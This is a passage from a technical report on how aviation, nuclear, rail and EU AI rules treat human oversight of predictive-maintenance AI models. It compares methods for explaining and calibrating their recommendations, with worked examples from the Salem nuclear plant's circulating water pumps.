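| Not high-risk | No; only general duties such as AI literacy | Already in force |

For machinery and aviation, EU law requires the Commission to reflect or take into account the AI Act's design requirements, which include Articles 13 and 14. This does not extend to Article 26's duty to give overseers competence, authority and support, so that duty will have to come from other law, such as aviation's rules on maintenance staff.

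If a plant puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act applies only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready. Under these rules, a model that a private water company installs in November 2027 could run for years without meeting Article 14. Maintenance models need regular retraining, so plants should ask the supplier before they buy whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

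### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI applications by how much they leave to people. Its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (Issue 2, 2024) has three levels:

- **Level 1, assistance:** The system supports a person's analysis (1A) or choice of action (1B).
- **Level 2, human-AI teaming:** The system makes decisions and acts, either under a person's direction (2A) or with more shared authority under supervision (2B).
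- **Level 3, advanced automation:** The system acts largely by itself, and people can override it only in some circumstances (3A) or not at all (3B).

A model that diagnoses a worn bearing would be Level 1A, and one that recommends replacing it would be Level 1B. If the software also issued the work order, it would come closer to Level 2.

The paper's guidance on explanation is more specific than Article 13. Developers should decide whether the user needs an explanation for each relevant output, how detailed it should be, and when it should appear. Users should be able to ask for more detail, and their training should cover what to do when the system reports low confidence or data outside its intended range. The paper also includes objectives for teamwork between the user and the system, covering shared situational awareness, cross-checks by the user, and how the system responds when the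 user rejects a proposal.

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has begun to turn it into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2 (NPA 2025-07). It plans a second proposal that would apply them to particular parts of aviation. The AI Act's design requirements are likely to reach aircraft maintenance through this process.

Under existing EU maintenance rules, a model can inform decisions about defects and release to service but cannot make them. Only authorised certifying staff can decide, using approved maintenance data, whether a defect seriously endangers flight safety and which repairs can wait, except in cases that the airline's approved minimum equipment list covers. Certifying staff also issue the certificate of release to service after the work.

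The US position is similar. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours working within the existing safety system and introducing AI step by step. It warns against describing AI as a person, because people must remain responsible. It also distinguishes models that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, which are harder to assure.

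Under US regulations, the owner or operating company is primarily responsible for keeping the aircraft airworthy. The person who approves it for return to service signs the maintenance record and adds their certificate number, and the signature covers only the work performed. These rules also limit overrides. If the manufacturer's mandatory limits require replacing a part after a set number of flights, neither a model's "healthy" output nor an experienced mechanic's judgement can extend the part's life. Airlines need FAA authorisation, described in Advisory Circular 43-218 (2022), to replace some scheduled tasks with continuous monitoring.

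### Nuclear power

The NRC's maintenance rule (10 CFR 50.65) is the US rule that matters most for the pumps at Salem, though it does not mention AI. It requires plants to monitor the performance or condition of important equipment against goals, or to show that preventive maintenance keeps it working. The rule also covers equipment that is not safety-related if its failure could shut down the reactor or start a safety system. It probably covers Salem's circulating water pumps, since their loss in 1994 was followed by a reactor shutdown and the start of a safety system.

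The rule still applies when an operator overrides the model. An operator who postpones a cleaning against the model's advice remains bound by the plant's performance goals for the pump. Taking a pump out of service for extra work leaves fewer in reserve, so an operator who orders that work must take account of the duty to assess and manage the added risk before maintenance begins.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) gives a rough scale of autonomy, from systems that assist human decisions to machines that decide without human intervention. VIPER is at the lower end. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators, recommends judging a system by both its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. It also discusses human factors and upkeep over the system's life.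 The paper creates no new duties, and existing nuclear standards continue to apply.

The UK's binding rule is also an older one, Condition 28 of the standard nuclear site licence. It requires qualified and experienced people to carry out maintenance that may affect safety, under the supervision of someone the company has appointed. The work must follow a written schedule, so a company that wants to use a model to lengthen maintenance intervals has to change the schedule through the proper process. Canada sets its expectations for maintenance programmes in regulatory document REGDOC-2.6.2.

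The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covers maintenance in its safety guide SSG-74 (2022), which leaves responsibility with the organisation that runs the plant. IAEA standards bind operators only where their governments or regulators adopt them.

### Railways

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has decided against special rules for AI. In its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026*, ORR states that its role is to ensure that companies' use of AI is transparent, governable and auditable, not to regulate AI itself. Railway companies are to manage digital risks within their existing safety management systems, like any other safety risk.

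This approach is reasonable for maintenance, since a cracked axle is equally dangerous whether a person or a model missed it. But existing systems may have no procedure for a model that drifts, or for a supplier that changes the model remotely. The plan does not specifically require that maintenance staff receive an explanation or be able to override a recommendation.

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) promised more detail by the end of September in its press release, *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026). The detail was due in a Digital Safety Strategy and a "strategic risk chapter" on managing digital systems throughout their lives. It is unclear whether these came out on time, so railway companies should check with ORR before treating the action plan as its latest position. ORR also planned to update its guidance on the main railway safety regulations, known as ROGS,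 by the end of December 2026. A review of those regulations had found that few companies knew about the existing guidance and standards.

ROGS itself is binding. Among other things, it requires every vehicle on the main line to have an assigned "entity in charge of maintenance", which must have a system for keeping the vehicle safe to run. A company in this role remains responsible for maintenance even if it buys a model's advice.

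### Cybersecurity guidance and technical standards

In December 2025, US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and their partners in several other countries also published guidance on AI in industrial control, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to understand the AI and its risks, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and a safe way to fail. They say people remain responsible for functional safety. They also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails, a risk that the AI Act's articles on oversight do not mention.

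Functional-safety standards cover the systems that must work to prevent an accident, such as an automatic shutdown. The basic standard, IEC 61508, advises against using AI to correct software faults above the lowest of its four safety integrity levels. A maintenance recommender is usually outside the safety function but can still affect it. If the recommender advises against testing a shutdown valve, the valve may be stuck when the plant has to shut down. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) has a category for AI with such indirect effects, and discusses transparency and explainability among the properties that engineers should consider.

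ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers whether people can control automated AI systems, including how control passes between person and machine. These documents are voluntary unless a law, licence or contract makes them compulsory. A plant can use them to structure its own requirements even where no regulator requires them.

### The main sources compared

The binding maintenance rules make clear who decides but contain nothing specific about how that person should understand a model. The AI Act and the newer guidance cover understanding but set no general measure of whether oversight works. EASA's objectives come closest because they require developers to justify the explanation for each output, but they set no minimum share of errors that users must catch. Plants therefore have to define their own test of oversight.

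| Source | Binding? | On explanation | On override | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Yes, for high-risk systems they cover directly | Output that deployers can interpret; instructions on limits | Ability to disregard, reverse or stop; overseers with authority. No test of effectiveness | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EASA concept paper | No; rulemaking under way | Content, detail and timing suited to the user | Cross-checks and rejection of proposals in human-AI teaming | 2024; rules proposed November 2025 |
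| EU and US aircraft maintenance rules | Yes | Nothing specific to models | Authorised people decide and sign, within mandatory limits | In force |
| US nuclear maintenance rule | Yes | Nothing specific to models | Plant stays responsible and manages the risk of added work | In force |
| UK nuclear licence condition 28 | Yes | Nothing specific to models | Qualified people carry out and supervise the work | In force |
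| Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators' paper | No | Part of human factors | Human role depends on autonomy and consequences. No test of effectiveness | 2024 |
| Office of Rail and Road action plan | No, but ROGS is | General aim of transparency | Nothing specific | May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity agencies' principles | No | Staff should understand the AI | Human oversight and a safe way to fail. No test of effectiveness | December 2025 |
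| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 8200 | Only if a law, licence or contract requires them | Explainability as a property to consider | Control and its transfer between person and machine | 2024 |

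## Choosing how the model explains its recommendations

None of these rules specifies which kind of explanation a plant should use. The plant can choose an interpretable model, whose structure a person can follow, or it can use any model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. A post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the model, so its faithfulness matters. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the output.

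An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A model estimates the probability of a bearing fault in a circulating water pump from a vibration sensor and a temperature sensor, and both now read high. The plant orders an inspection when the probability reaches 0.50. The output depends on which of the high readings the model receives, with a normal value standing in for any that is missing:

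| High readings the model receives | Fault probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Vibration only | 0.30 |
| Temperature only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.80 |

### Decision trees and rules

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. For the bearing, the first question might be whether vibration exceeds a threshold, and the second whether temperature does. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if vibration and temperature are both high, inspect the bearing". Kalogeropoulos and colleagues propose if-then rules for ships, including fuzzy rules that use words such as "high" instead of exact limits.

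The path through a decision tree shows which readings led to the advice and at what thresholds. This explanation is faithful because the model follows the same path to calculate the advice. But a tree with hundreds of branches is no easier to follow than a neural network, and a tiny change in a reading near a threshold can reverse the advice. Engineers may also mistake a learned threshold for an engineering limit. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a model built from learned rules, warns that such rules can reflect measurement errors or sampling patterns, and that experts should validate them before anyone treats them as diagnostic thresholds.

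### Additive models

An additive model calculates a separate effect for each reading and adds the effects up:

output = baseline + effect of vibration + effect of temperature.

With a generalized additive model, engineers can plot each effect as a curve and see how much a sensor reading contributes to the prediction at its current value. A popular version, the explainable boosting machine, learns these curves from many small decision trees.

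Additive models can miss interactions, where two readings together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the bearing example, high vibration alone adds 0.25 to the baseline of 0.05 and high temperature alone adds 0.10, so simple addition gives 0.40, half the actual 0.80. Classifiers usually add effects on the log-odds scale instead, but that still gives only about 0.59. Developers can include an extra term for a pair of sensors, but this adds another graph to read.

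*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models lose performance when complex interactions dominate. These models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data (data arranged in rows and columns), especially when the dataset is small. Salem's hourly pump readings are tabular.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 general datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were fairly consistently the best at predicting numbers. No method led reliably at sorting cases into classes. A plant that wants to forecast remaining useful life could therefore start with an explainable boosting machine, but for diagnosis it should test several methods on its own data.

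### Physics-based residuals

A residual is the measured value minus the value an engineer would expect under current conditions. For a waterbox, the expected value comes from a heat balance:

temperature rise = heat removed ÷ (water flow × heat capacity).

Suppose the expected temperature rise at today's load is 18 °F and the measured rise is 20 °F. The residual is 2 °F, which is what a 10% loss of flow would produce. The residual shows whether the equipment is behaving as it should right now. It is in a unit engineers already use, and it accounts for changes in load that would make a fixed alarm limit unreliable.

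Some machine-learning systems do something similar by learning to reproduce normal data and raising an alarm when the error is large. They take their expected values from past records instead of physics, so they may treat a slow fault as normal if it was already present in those records.

A residual alone doesn't show what caused it. The extra 2 °F could come from fouling, a biased thermometer or an incorrect heat-load figure. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) tested a model built to tell such causes apart in simulated oilfield data. At the main site, the model labelled about 16% of fault periods as cyberattacks and 19% as normal. The percentages would differ for a pump, but engineers working on one face the same ambiguity.

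### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works on any model. It makes many altered copies of the current readings, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the current readings. The slopes of the simple model show which changes move the output most near those readings.

Agarwal, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption*, tried LIME on the Salem pumps. In one case, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, diagnosed waterbox fouling with 82% confidence. The LIME chart showed contributions towards fouling in green and those towards "healthy" in red.

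Because LIME picks its altered copies at random, two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *Bridging the Gap* (Amin, 2026), a thesis on explanations for engineers, gives an example of this for a single gas-turbine reading. Developers can fix the random numbers so that every run gives the same result, but this only hides the uncertainty. LIME's straight-line approximation may also describe the model poorly if the model's output changes abruptly near the case being explained.

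### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) treats each reading as a team member and divides up the model's output. The share of reading *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of readings and the sum runs over every set S of readings that excludes *i*. The term v(S) is the output when the model receives only the readings in S, and |S| is the number of readings in that set. In effect, the formula adds the readings one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that *i* makes.

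Two sensors have only two orders:

- **Vibration:** Added first, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.30, a change of 0.25. Added second, it raises it from 0.15 to 0.80, a change of 0.65. The average is 0.45.
- **Temperature:** Added first, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.15, a change of 0.10. Added second, it raises it from 0.30 to 0.80, a change of 0.50. The average is 0.30.

The two shares sum to 0.75, the full rise from the baseline of 0.05 to this output of 0.80. Each share is the amount one reading contributed to that rise.

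The shares describe the model's output and do not identify the physical cause. If the vibration sensor had come loose and sent the same high reading from a sound bearing, the model would still output 0.80 and vibration would still receive 0.45. SHAP also cannot assign a share to evidence the model never received, such as Salem's hand-measured inlet pressure. The Salem models use the week of the year as an input, so SHAP might attribute much of a fouling diagnosis to that input, even though the cause is grass in the river.

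To find the cause, someone has to connect the readings to the physics or open the machine. Amin begins to make the connection to physics by checking SHAP explanations of a bearing-wear model against the pump affinity laws, which relate a pump's speed to its flow, pressure and power. If the explanation and the physics disagree, engineers have a reason to question the model.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation shows what reading would have changed the recommendation, such as "If the temperature difference had been 2 °F lower, the model would not have recommended cleaning." From this, the operator can see which sensor to check and how large an error would matter. If the thermometer is accurate to 0.5 °F, measurement error alone can't explain the recommendation.

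In the bearing example, replacing either high reading with a normal one takes the probability below 0.50, so correcting an error in either reading would be enough to cancel the inspection. With a normal temperature reading, the model's output is 0.30. Subtracting temperature's Shapley value of 0.30 from the original 0.80 gives 0.50, which wrongly suggests that the plant would still order the inspection. An operator who wants to know whether the temperature sensor is worth checking should therefore ask for the counterfactual.

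A search for counterfactuals may find several equally small changes, and some may be physically impossible, such as a motor drawing much less current while doing the same work. Developers should limit the search to combinations of readings the pump can really produce. Operators also need to remember that a counterfactual concerns the reading and is not a repair instruction, since cooling the sensor would change its reading without repairing the bearing.

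### Similar past cases

Software can also search the plant's records for the readings most like the current ones and show what technicians found each time. One diagnostic method, k-nearest neighbours, relies entirely on this search and outputs the most common diagnosis among the closest matches.

An explanation that shows similar past cases needs little training to use, because engineers already reason from such cases. Its quality depends on the work orders and on how the software measures similarity. It will be weakest for rare faults, because even the closest match may not be close. The display should show how close each match is and include cases where technicians found no fault, because a list of confirmed faults makes every alert look justified.

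### Testing accuracy against explainability

In their 2023 report, Walker and colleagues used the Salem pumps to test many engineers' assumption that an explainable model has to be less accurate. They compared six methods for distinguishing waterbox fouling from healthy operation using seven inputs. Two of the methods, a neural network and XGBoost (which combines many trees), were complex. The other four were a decision tree, k-nearest neighbours, a simple Bayesian model and a linear classifier.

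The researchers divided the data in three ways. First, they trained on a random 80% of the records and tested on the rest. Second, they split the pumps into six pairs, trained on some pairs and tested on the others, which is closer to using a model on a pump that was not in its training data. Both schemes used equal numbers of healthy and fouling records. Third, they trained on two, three or five healthy records for each fouling record. They tried up to 1,000 settings for each method and reported the median recall, the proportion of real fouling that the models detected.

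| Method | Equal numbers, one pair held out for testing | Equal numbers, five pairs held out | Five healthy records per fouling record, one pair held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Bayesian model | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Linear classifier | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

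The decision tree and the neural network had equal scores, and making the neural network larger brought no significant improvement. Walker and colleagues conclude that simple and complex models perform comparably on well-prepared data. This slightly overstates the result, since the linear classifier and k-nearest neighbours were clearly behind, but the results do show that the most readable model need not be the least accurate. The report's executive summary nevertheless calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy "inherent".

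The 0.00 for decision trees is a median, so at least half the trees detected no fouling, but a well-tuned tree might have done better. The settings also seem to have prevented trees from splitting any group smaller than 10% to 50% of the training data. Fouling made up only 17% of the records in that test, so many trees probably could not isolate it. Still, the neural network and XGBoost performed much better under the same conditions.

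Salem's full dataset has almost four healthy records for each fouling record. The researchers balanced it by discarding healthy records, which is easy with 46,000 fouling records. The pump's diffuser fault has about 350 healthy records for each faulty one, and the experiment did not cover faults that rare.

It also did not measure false alarms. Recall measures only the share of actual faults that a model detects, although the researchers say they chose it partly to reduce false alarms. A model that labelled every record as fouling would have a recall of 1.00 but would send technicians out every day.

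*Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (Zhu, Ebel and colleagues, 2022) describes software that uses a readable model to recommend what to do with gas-turbine parts when the repair manual doesn't cover the damage. The model, a decision tree trained on engineers' past decisions, recommends using the part as it is, reworking it or scrapping it. Engineers make the final decision, and the system uses their corrections to refine the model.

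The system is deliberately cautious and recommends the most serious option with a probability above 30%. If the decision tree gives 40% to "use as is", 22% to "rework" and 38% to "scrap", the system recommends scrapping the part. This rule cut the share of overly optimistic recommendations from 8% to 5%, with only a small loss of overall accuracy. But the path through the tree no longer fully explains the recommendation, so the display has to show the rule too. Zhu and colleagues consider their requirement for understandable results met because they chose decision trees, but they did not test whether engineers understood the output or how much accuracy a more complex model would have added.

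### Faithfulness and stability

One way to test a post-hoc explanation is to delete the inputs it ranks highest. If the explanation is faithful, this should change the output much more than deleting random inputs. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found that deleting the top five inputs changed the predicted probabilities by an average of 18.3 percentage points for SHAP and 16.3 for LIME, against 4.7 for random deletion. Both methods therefore identified inputs that the models used, though the data concerned freight shipments rather than maintenance.

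*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on forecasts of remaining useful life, using simulated data from aircraft engines. It did not cover SHAP or LIME. Two of the methods tested were integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity as the inputs move from a baseline to their actual values, and occlusion, which blanks out small pieces of data and measures the effect. Deleting the 20% of the data ranked most important moved the forecast by about 36 cycles for integrated gradients and 35 for occlusion, on a scale capped at 125.

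The third method displayed attention weights, which a transformer, a type of neural network, uses to combine information from different times. Deleting the top 20% by attention weight moved the forecast by only 13 cycles. This comparison is not quite fair because the attention weights came from a different network and the researchers did not include random deletion. But the attention maps could only highlight times, so engineers should not use them to decide which sensor matters.

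The same experiment shows why "stable" needs a careful definition. When the researchers added a little noise to the sensor data, the rankings from all three methods barely changed, with correlations of about 0.98. This included attention weights, which were much less faithful than the other two. But when the researchers retrained the network from a different random start, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion.

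Plants retrain their models regularly, so an operator may see a different sensor highlighted after an update even though nothing about the pump has changed. The display should therefore show which version of the model produced an explanation. Before releasing an update, developers should compare the old and new explanations on the same stored cases.

#### Correlated sensors

Sensors on one machine often rise and fall together, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them. Suppose the plant adds a second vibration sensor to the bearing that always matches the first, and the model needs only one of them. The output is still 0.80, but each vibration sensor now receives 0.19 and temperature receives 0.37. Temperature now ranks first instead of second, although the bearing's condition has not changed. Developers can avoid this by treating the two vibration sensors as a single input.

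Many methods measure a reading's contribution by changing it while holding the others fixed. When readings are correlated, this can also create combinations that never occur, such as hot motor windings with almost no current. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) argues that methods that ignore these correlations are unreliable for finding the root cause of a problem in a complex monitoring system.

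In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how well they could rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations alone. On 13 real datasets, none chosen for maintenance, SHAP did best and LIME worst, by a margin of 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of LIME's deficit disappeared when the researchers rescaled its effects, so the sizes of the bars in a LIME chart are probably less reliable than their directions. SHAP's lead over a simpler method that averages the effect of each input also disappeared on artificial data with independent inputs. A plant should therefore test explanation methods on its own correlated data rather than rely on a general ranking.

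In the same study, a deliberately damaged explanation scored higher than the intact one on some widely used metrics for rating explanations. If a supplier quotes an "explanation quality" score, the plant should ask whether the score falls when someone scrambles the explanation.

#### Disagreement between methods

Two explanation methods often rank the same inputs differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier research in which the median correlation between the rankings of common methods was below 0.5. Some disagreement is normal because the methods calculate different things. LIME measures slopes near the current readings, while SHAP measures the change from a baseline. Before concluding that one method is wrong, an analyst should check that both explain the same output and use the same baseline.

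*LiteInception* (2026), a system for diagnosing faults in light aircraft, handles disagreement between explanation methods by running four of them and treating a sensor as critical only if all four rank it in their top five. This filter is sensible, but the four methods can share a weakness, such as poor handling of correlated sensors. The developers also used only cases that the model had diagnosed correctly, so their results don't show how well the methods agree when the diagnosis is wrong, which is when an operator most needs an explanation.

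### Explanations that technicians can use

Even a faithful explanation may be of little use to a maintenance technician. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) describes the output of SHAP and LIME as scores and plots designed for model developers and data scientists. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, similarly argue that such methods rarely give factory workers anything to act on. Their example is a system that uses SHAP to identify a chest sensor and maximum heart rate as the main predictors of workers' fatigue. An instruction to change the height of a bench would be more useful to a supervisor.

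The complaint is convincing, though it is supported more by argument and examples than by experiments with technicians. For example, a pump explanation that reads "outboard bearing temperature: +0.12" means little to most people, while "The outboard bearing is 12 °F hotter than usual at this load; check the oil level" is much clearer. Amin's thesis converts SHAP plots into short texts and markings on the pump's performance curve, a graph pump engineers already know.

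Turning a SHAP attribution into a suggested check adds information that the attribution does not contain. SHAP can show that the bearing temperature raised the fault probability, but an engineer or a fault manual has to supply the link from a hot bearing to low oil. If the display merges the attribution with that link, a technician may think the model detected low oil when it only detected heat. The safest design shows the reading, its effect on the output and the suggested check separately, and gives a source for the check.

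### Interpretable models or post-hoc explanations

Some researchers think that plants and other users should avoid post-hoc explanations when the stakes are high, mainly because of concerns about faithfulness. Billa and colleagues point out that a post-hoc explanation is an approximation and may not reflect how the model reached its decision, while an interpretable model provides an exact account. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes reviews of the field for confusing explaining a black box with designing a model that needs no explanation, and notes that simple, accurate models exist for many real datasets.

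A second argument is that readable models help engineers improve the data. If a decision tree first splits on the week of the year, an engineer will notice and ask whether the model has learned about fouling or only about the season. Walker and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that more explainability can lead to better accuracy over several rounds of such corrections.

There is a good case for post-hoc methods where the data are difficult. In the Salem experiment, complex models did much better when fouling records were scarce, and records of most dangerous faults are scarcer still. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) accepts that complex models are not always more accurate, but suggests that explanation methods can ease the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where they are. It adds that an explanation has to be simple enough for its audience without leaving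 out the model's essential features. A plant that buys a monitoring service also often cannot choose the type of model, and in that case a tested post-hoc explanation is better than none.

The measurements partly support both sides. Selbæk and Hammer found that predictions rebuilt from SHAP explanations were nearly as accurate as the original models, scoring 0.895 against 0.917 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. SHAP therefore captures most of what those models do. But an additive model trained directly on the data scored 0.900, and it needs no post-hoc explanation. The original models still score higher because they use interactions, which neither an additive model nor a list of attributions can show.

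#### Whether explanations pay for lower accuracy

Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, turn the choice into a calculation. They assume that an explanation makes maintenance cheaper because technicians know where to look. Acting on a model's alerts saves money if

cost of maintenance ÷ cost of failure < precision,

where precision is the proportion of alerts that are correct. In a published comparison of engine-fault models, a neural network had a precision of almost 1.00 for one fault, and a linear model had 0.65. The linear model's explanations would have to cut maintenance costs by about 35% to make up the difference.

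They also calculate a model's savings as a share of what a perfect predictor without explanations would save:

share = [ recall − α × r × (recall + false alarms per real failure) ] ÷ (1 − r).

Here r is the cost of maintenance divided by the cost of failure, and α is the cost of maintenance with an explanation divided by its cost without one. An explanation that cuts the cost by 20% therefore gives an α of 0.8. In a simulation of 300 components with r at 0.5, the less accurate model needed explanations that cut maintenance costs by 37% to match the more accurate one. When r fell below 0.22, no saving was large enough to close the gap.

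A failure of safety-critical equipment usually costs far more than maintenance. If it costs 100 times as much, r is 0.01, and even explanations that made maintenance free could raise the model's share to at most 1% above its recall. On this calculation, a plant should nearly always choose the model that catches more faults.

The calculation includes savings from cheaper repairs but not the benefit of catching extra faults, although the main reason for wanting explanations in such equipment is that an operator may use one to catch a wrong recommendation. The savings are also assumptions that nobody has measured. The question arises only if the interpretable model is less accurate, and the decision tree at Salem was not less accurate when the data were balanced.

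A reasonable policy is to start with an interpretable model and switch to a complex one only if it catches clearly more faults on pumps outside the training data, at an acceptable rate of false alarms. If the plant switches, it should test the post-hoc explanations as thoroughly as the model.

### Matching the method to the decision

Operators often need more than one kind of explanation for a single recommendation, because checking a sensor and planning a repair require different information.

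| Decision | Most useful method | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Is the pump behaving abnormally for today's load? | Physics-based residual | Sensor calibration and the inputs to the expected value |
| Does the advice make engineering sense? | Short decision tree or additive model; SHAP if the model is a black box | Correlated sensors and inputs the model lacks |
| Which sensor should someone verify before work starts? | Counterfactual | Whether the pump could really produce the changed reading |
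| Can the cleaning wait? | Trend in the residual, plus a counterfactual for the forecast | Which limit the forecast uses |
| What should technicians look for? | Similar past cases and their findings | Number and closeness of the matches |
| What is driving an unfamiliar model near this reading? | LIME | Whether repeated runs agree |
| Should developers release a retrained model? | Additive curves or SHAP values across many stored cases | Deletion test against random inputs, and agreement with the previous version |

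## Warning the operator when the model may be wrong

A faithful explanation can accompany a bad recommendation, because it shows how the model used the readings, not whether they were correct. The operator also needs to know whether the readings are correct and whether the training data contained similar ones.

### Sources of error in maintenance data

Dangerous failures are rare, and measuring the wear on machines that have not failed is expensive. Cipollini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Condition-based maintenance of naval propulsion systems*, point out that recording the true condition of a ship's propulsion machinery requires a dry dock and expert inspectors. The Navy's data were also confidential, so they used data from a simulated frigate.

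Oldfield and colleagues criticise this study because the simulation assumed calm water and perfect measurements. At sea, loads vary and shocks cause sudden damage. A sensor's error may also change with the surrounding temperature, which can look like wear. They don't mention that the simulator had been validated against real data, but their objection still holds. A good score on simulated data shows that a model can learn the simulator's rules, but the model still needs testing on real equipment in varied conditions.

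Real records have other problems. At Salem, Agarwal and colleagues found missing values, duplicate timestamps and text in place of numbers. They filled long gaps with a moving average over 500 to 700 hours, about three to four weeks. That may be acceptable for training, but on a live display it could make a dead sensor look like a healthy one with steady readings.

Operating conditions also change. The temperature of the motor's outboard bearing rises in summer, so a higher reading may reflect the weather more than the motor's condition. *Replay-guided Test-time Adaptation for Fault Diagnosis Under Unseen Operating Conditions* (2026) notes that developers can usually record data under only a few stable conditions, while machines in service keep changing load and mode.

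Even a successful repair can make a model wrong by changing the equipment's normal readings. In July 2018, fouling at one Salem pump raised the motor current from 231 to 245 amps. After technicians cleaned the waterbox in August, the current fell to 220 amps, 11 below its original level. If the next fouling also added 14 amps, the current would reach only 234, 3 above the old normal value. The river's temperature also affects the current, so engineers should check the new baseline before resetting the model to use it.

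### Calibrated probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted event happens. Suppose technicians open 100 waterboxes for which the model gave an 80% probability of fouling. If they find fouling in about 80, the model is calibrated at that level. If they find it in 60, the model is overconfident.

An operator can treat the random forest's 82% confidence in fouling at Salem as an 82% chance only if about 82% of earlier cases with similar scores turned out to be fouling. Many classifiers output a confidence that nobody has checked in this way.

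### Prediction intervals and conformal prediction

For a forecast, the equivalent is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value a stated share of the time. Its coverage is how often it actually does. Robinson argues in *Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Aircraft Engines with Risk-Aware Prediction Intervals* that without reliable uncertainty estimates, even accurate forecasts have limited value for safety-critical maintenance.

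Conformal prediction builds such intervals around the output of almost any model. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with pioneering it in the 1990s. For an invented set of fouling forecasts, the simplest version works like this:

1. Developers hold back 19 past cases of fouling that the model did not train on.
2. They forecast the remaining useful life in each case and record the size of the error in days.
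3. They sort the errors. For 90% coverage they take the 18th smallest, because 90% of 19 + 1 is 18. Suppose it is 9 days.
4. They add and subtract 9 days from each new forecast, so a forecast of 30 days becomes 21 to 39 days.

If the new case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest. Over 50 new cases, about 45 true values should fall inside their intervals.

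The lower end of the interval matters most to an operator who wants to postpone work. If the cleaning again takes 10 days, the operator has 11 days to decide instead of 20. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) similarly proposes removing a compressor when the lower end crosses the safety threshold.

By the same arithmetic, a 90% interval needs at least nine past cases, a 95% interval at least 19 and a 99% interval at least 99. Several of Salem's faults occurred once in more than a decade, so conformal prediction could not give a finite interval for them at any of these levels.

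For diagnoses, the method produces a set of possible answers instead of a range. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives a medical example in which the 95% set contains two diseases. A pump model might output "waterbox fouling or diffuser fault", which would warn the operator that cleaning the waterbox may not solve the problem.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old and new cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. It is also an average over all cases, so a model can reach 90% overall and still do much worse near the end of a component's life, when the forecast matters most.

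### How well the intervals hold up

Recent forecasts of remaining useful life have done well on data similar to their training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025), 95% intervals covered 93.5% to 95.2% of the true values for simulated engines. In the compressor study, the 95% intervals were neither systematically too narrow nor too wide in the three scenarios checked. The intervals narrowed as failure approached.

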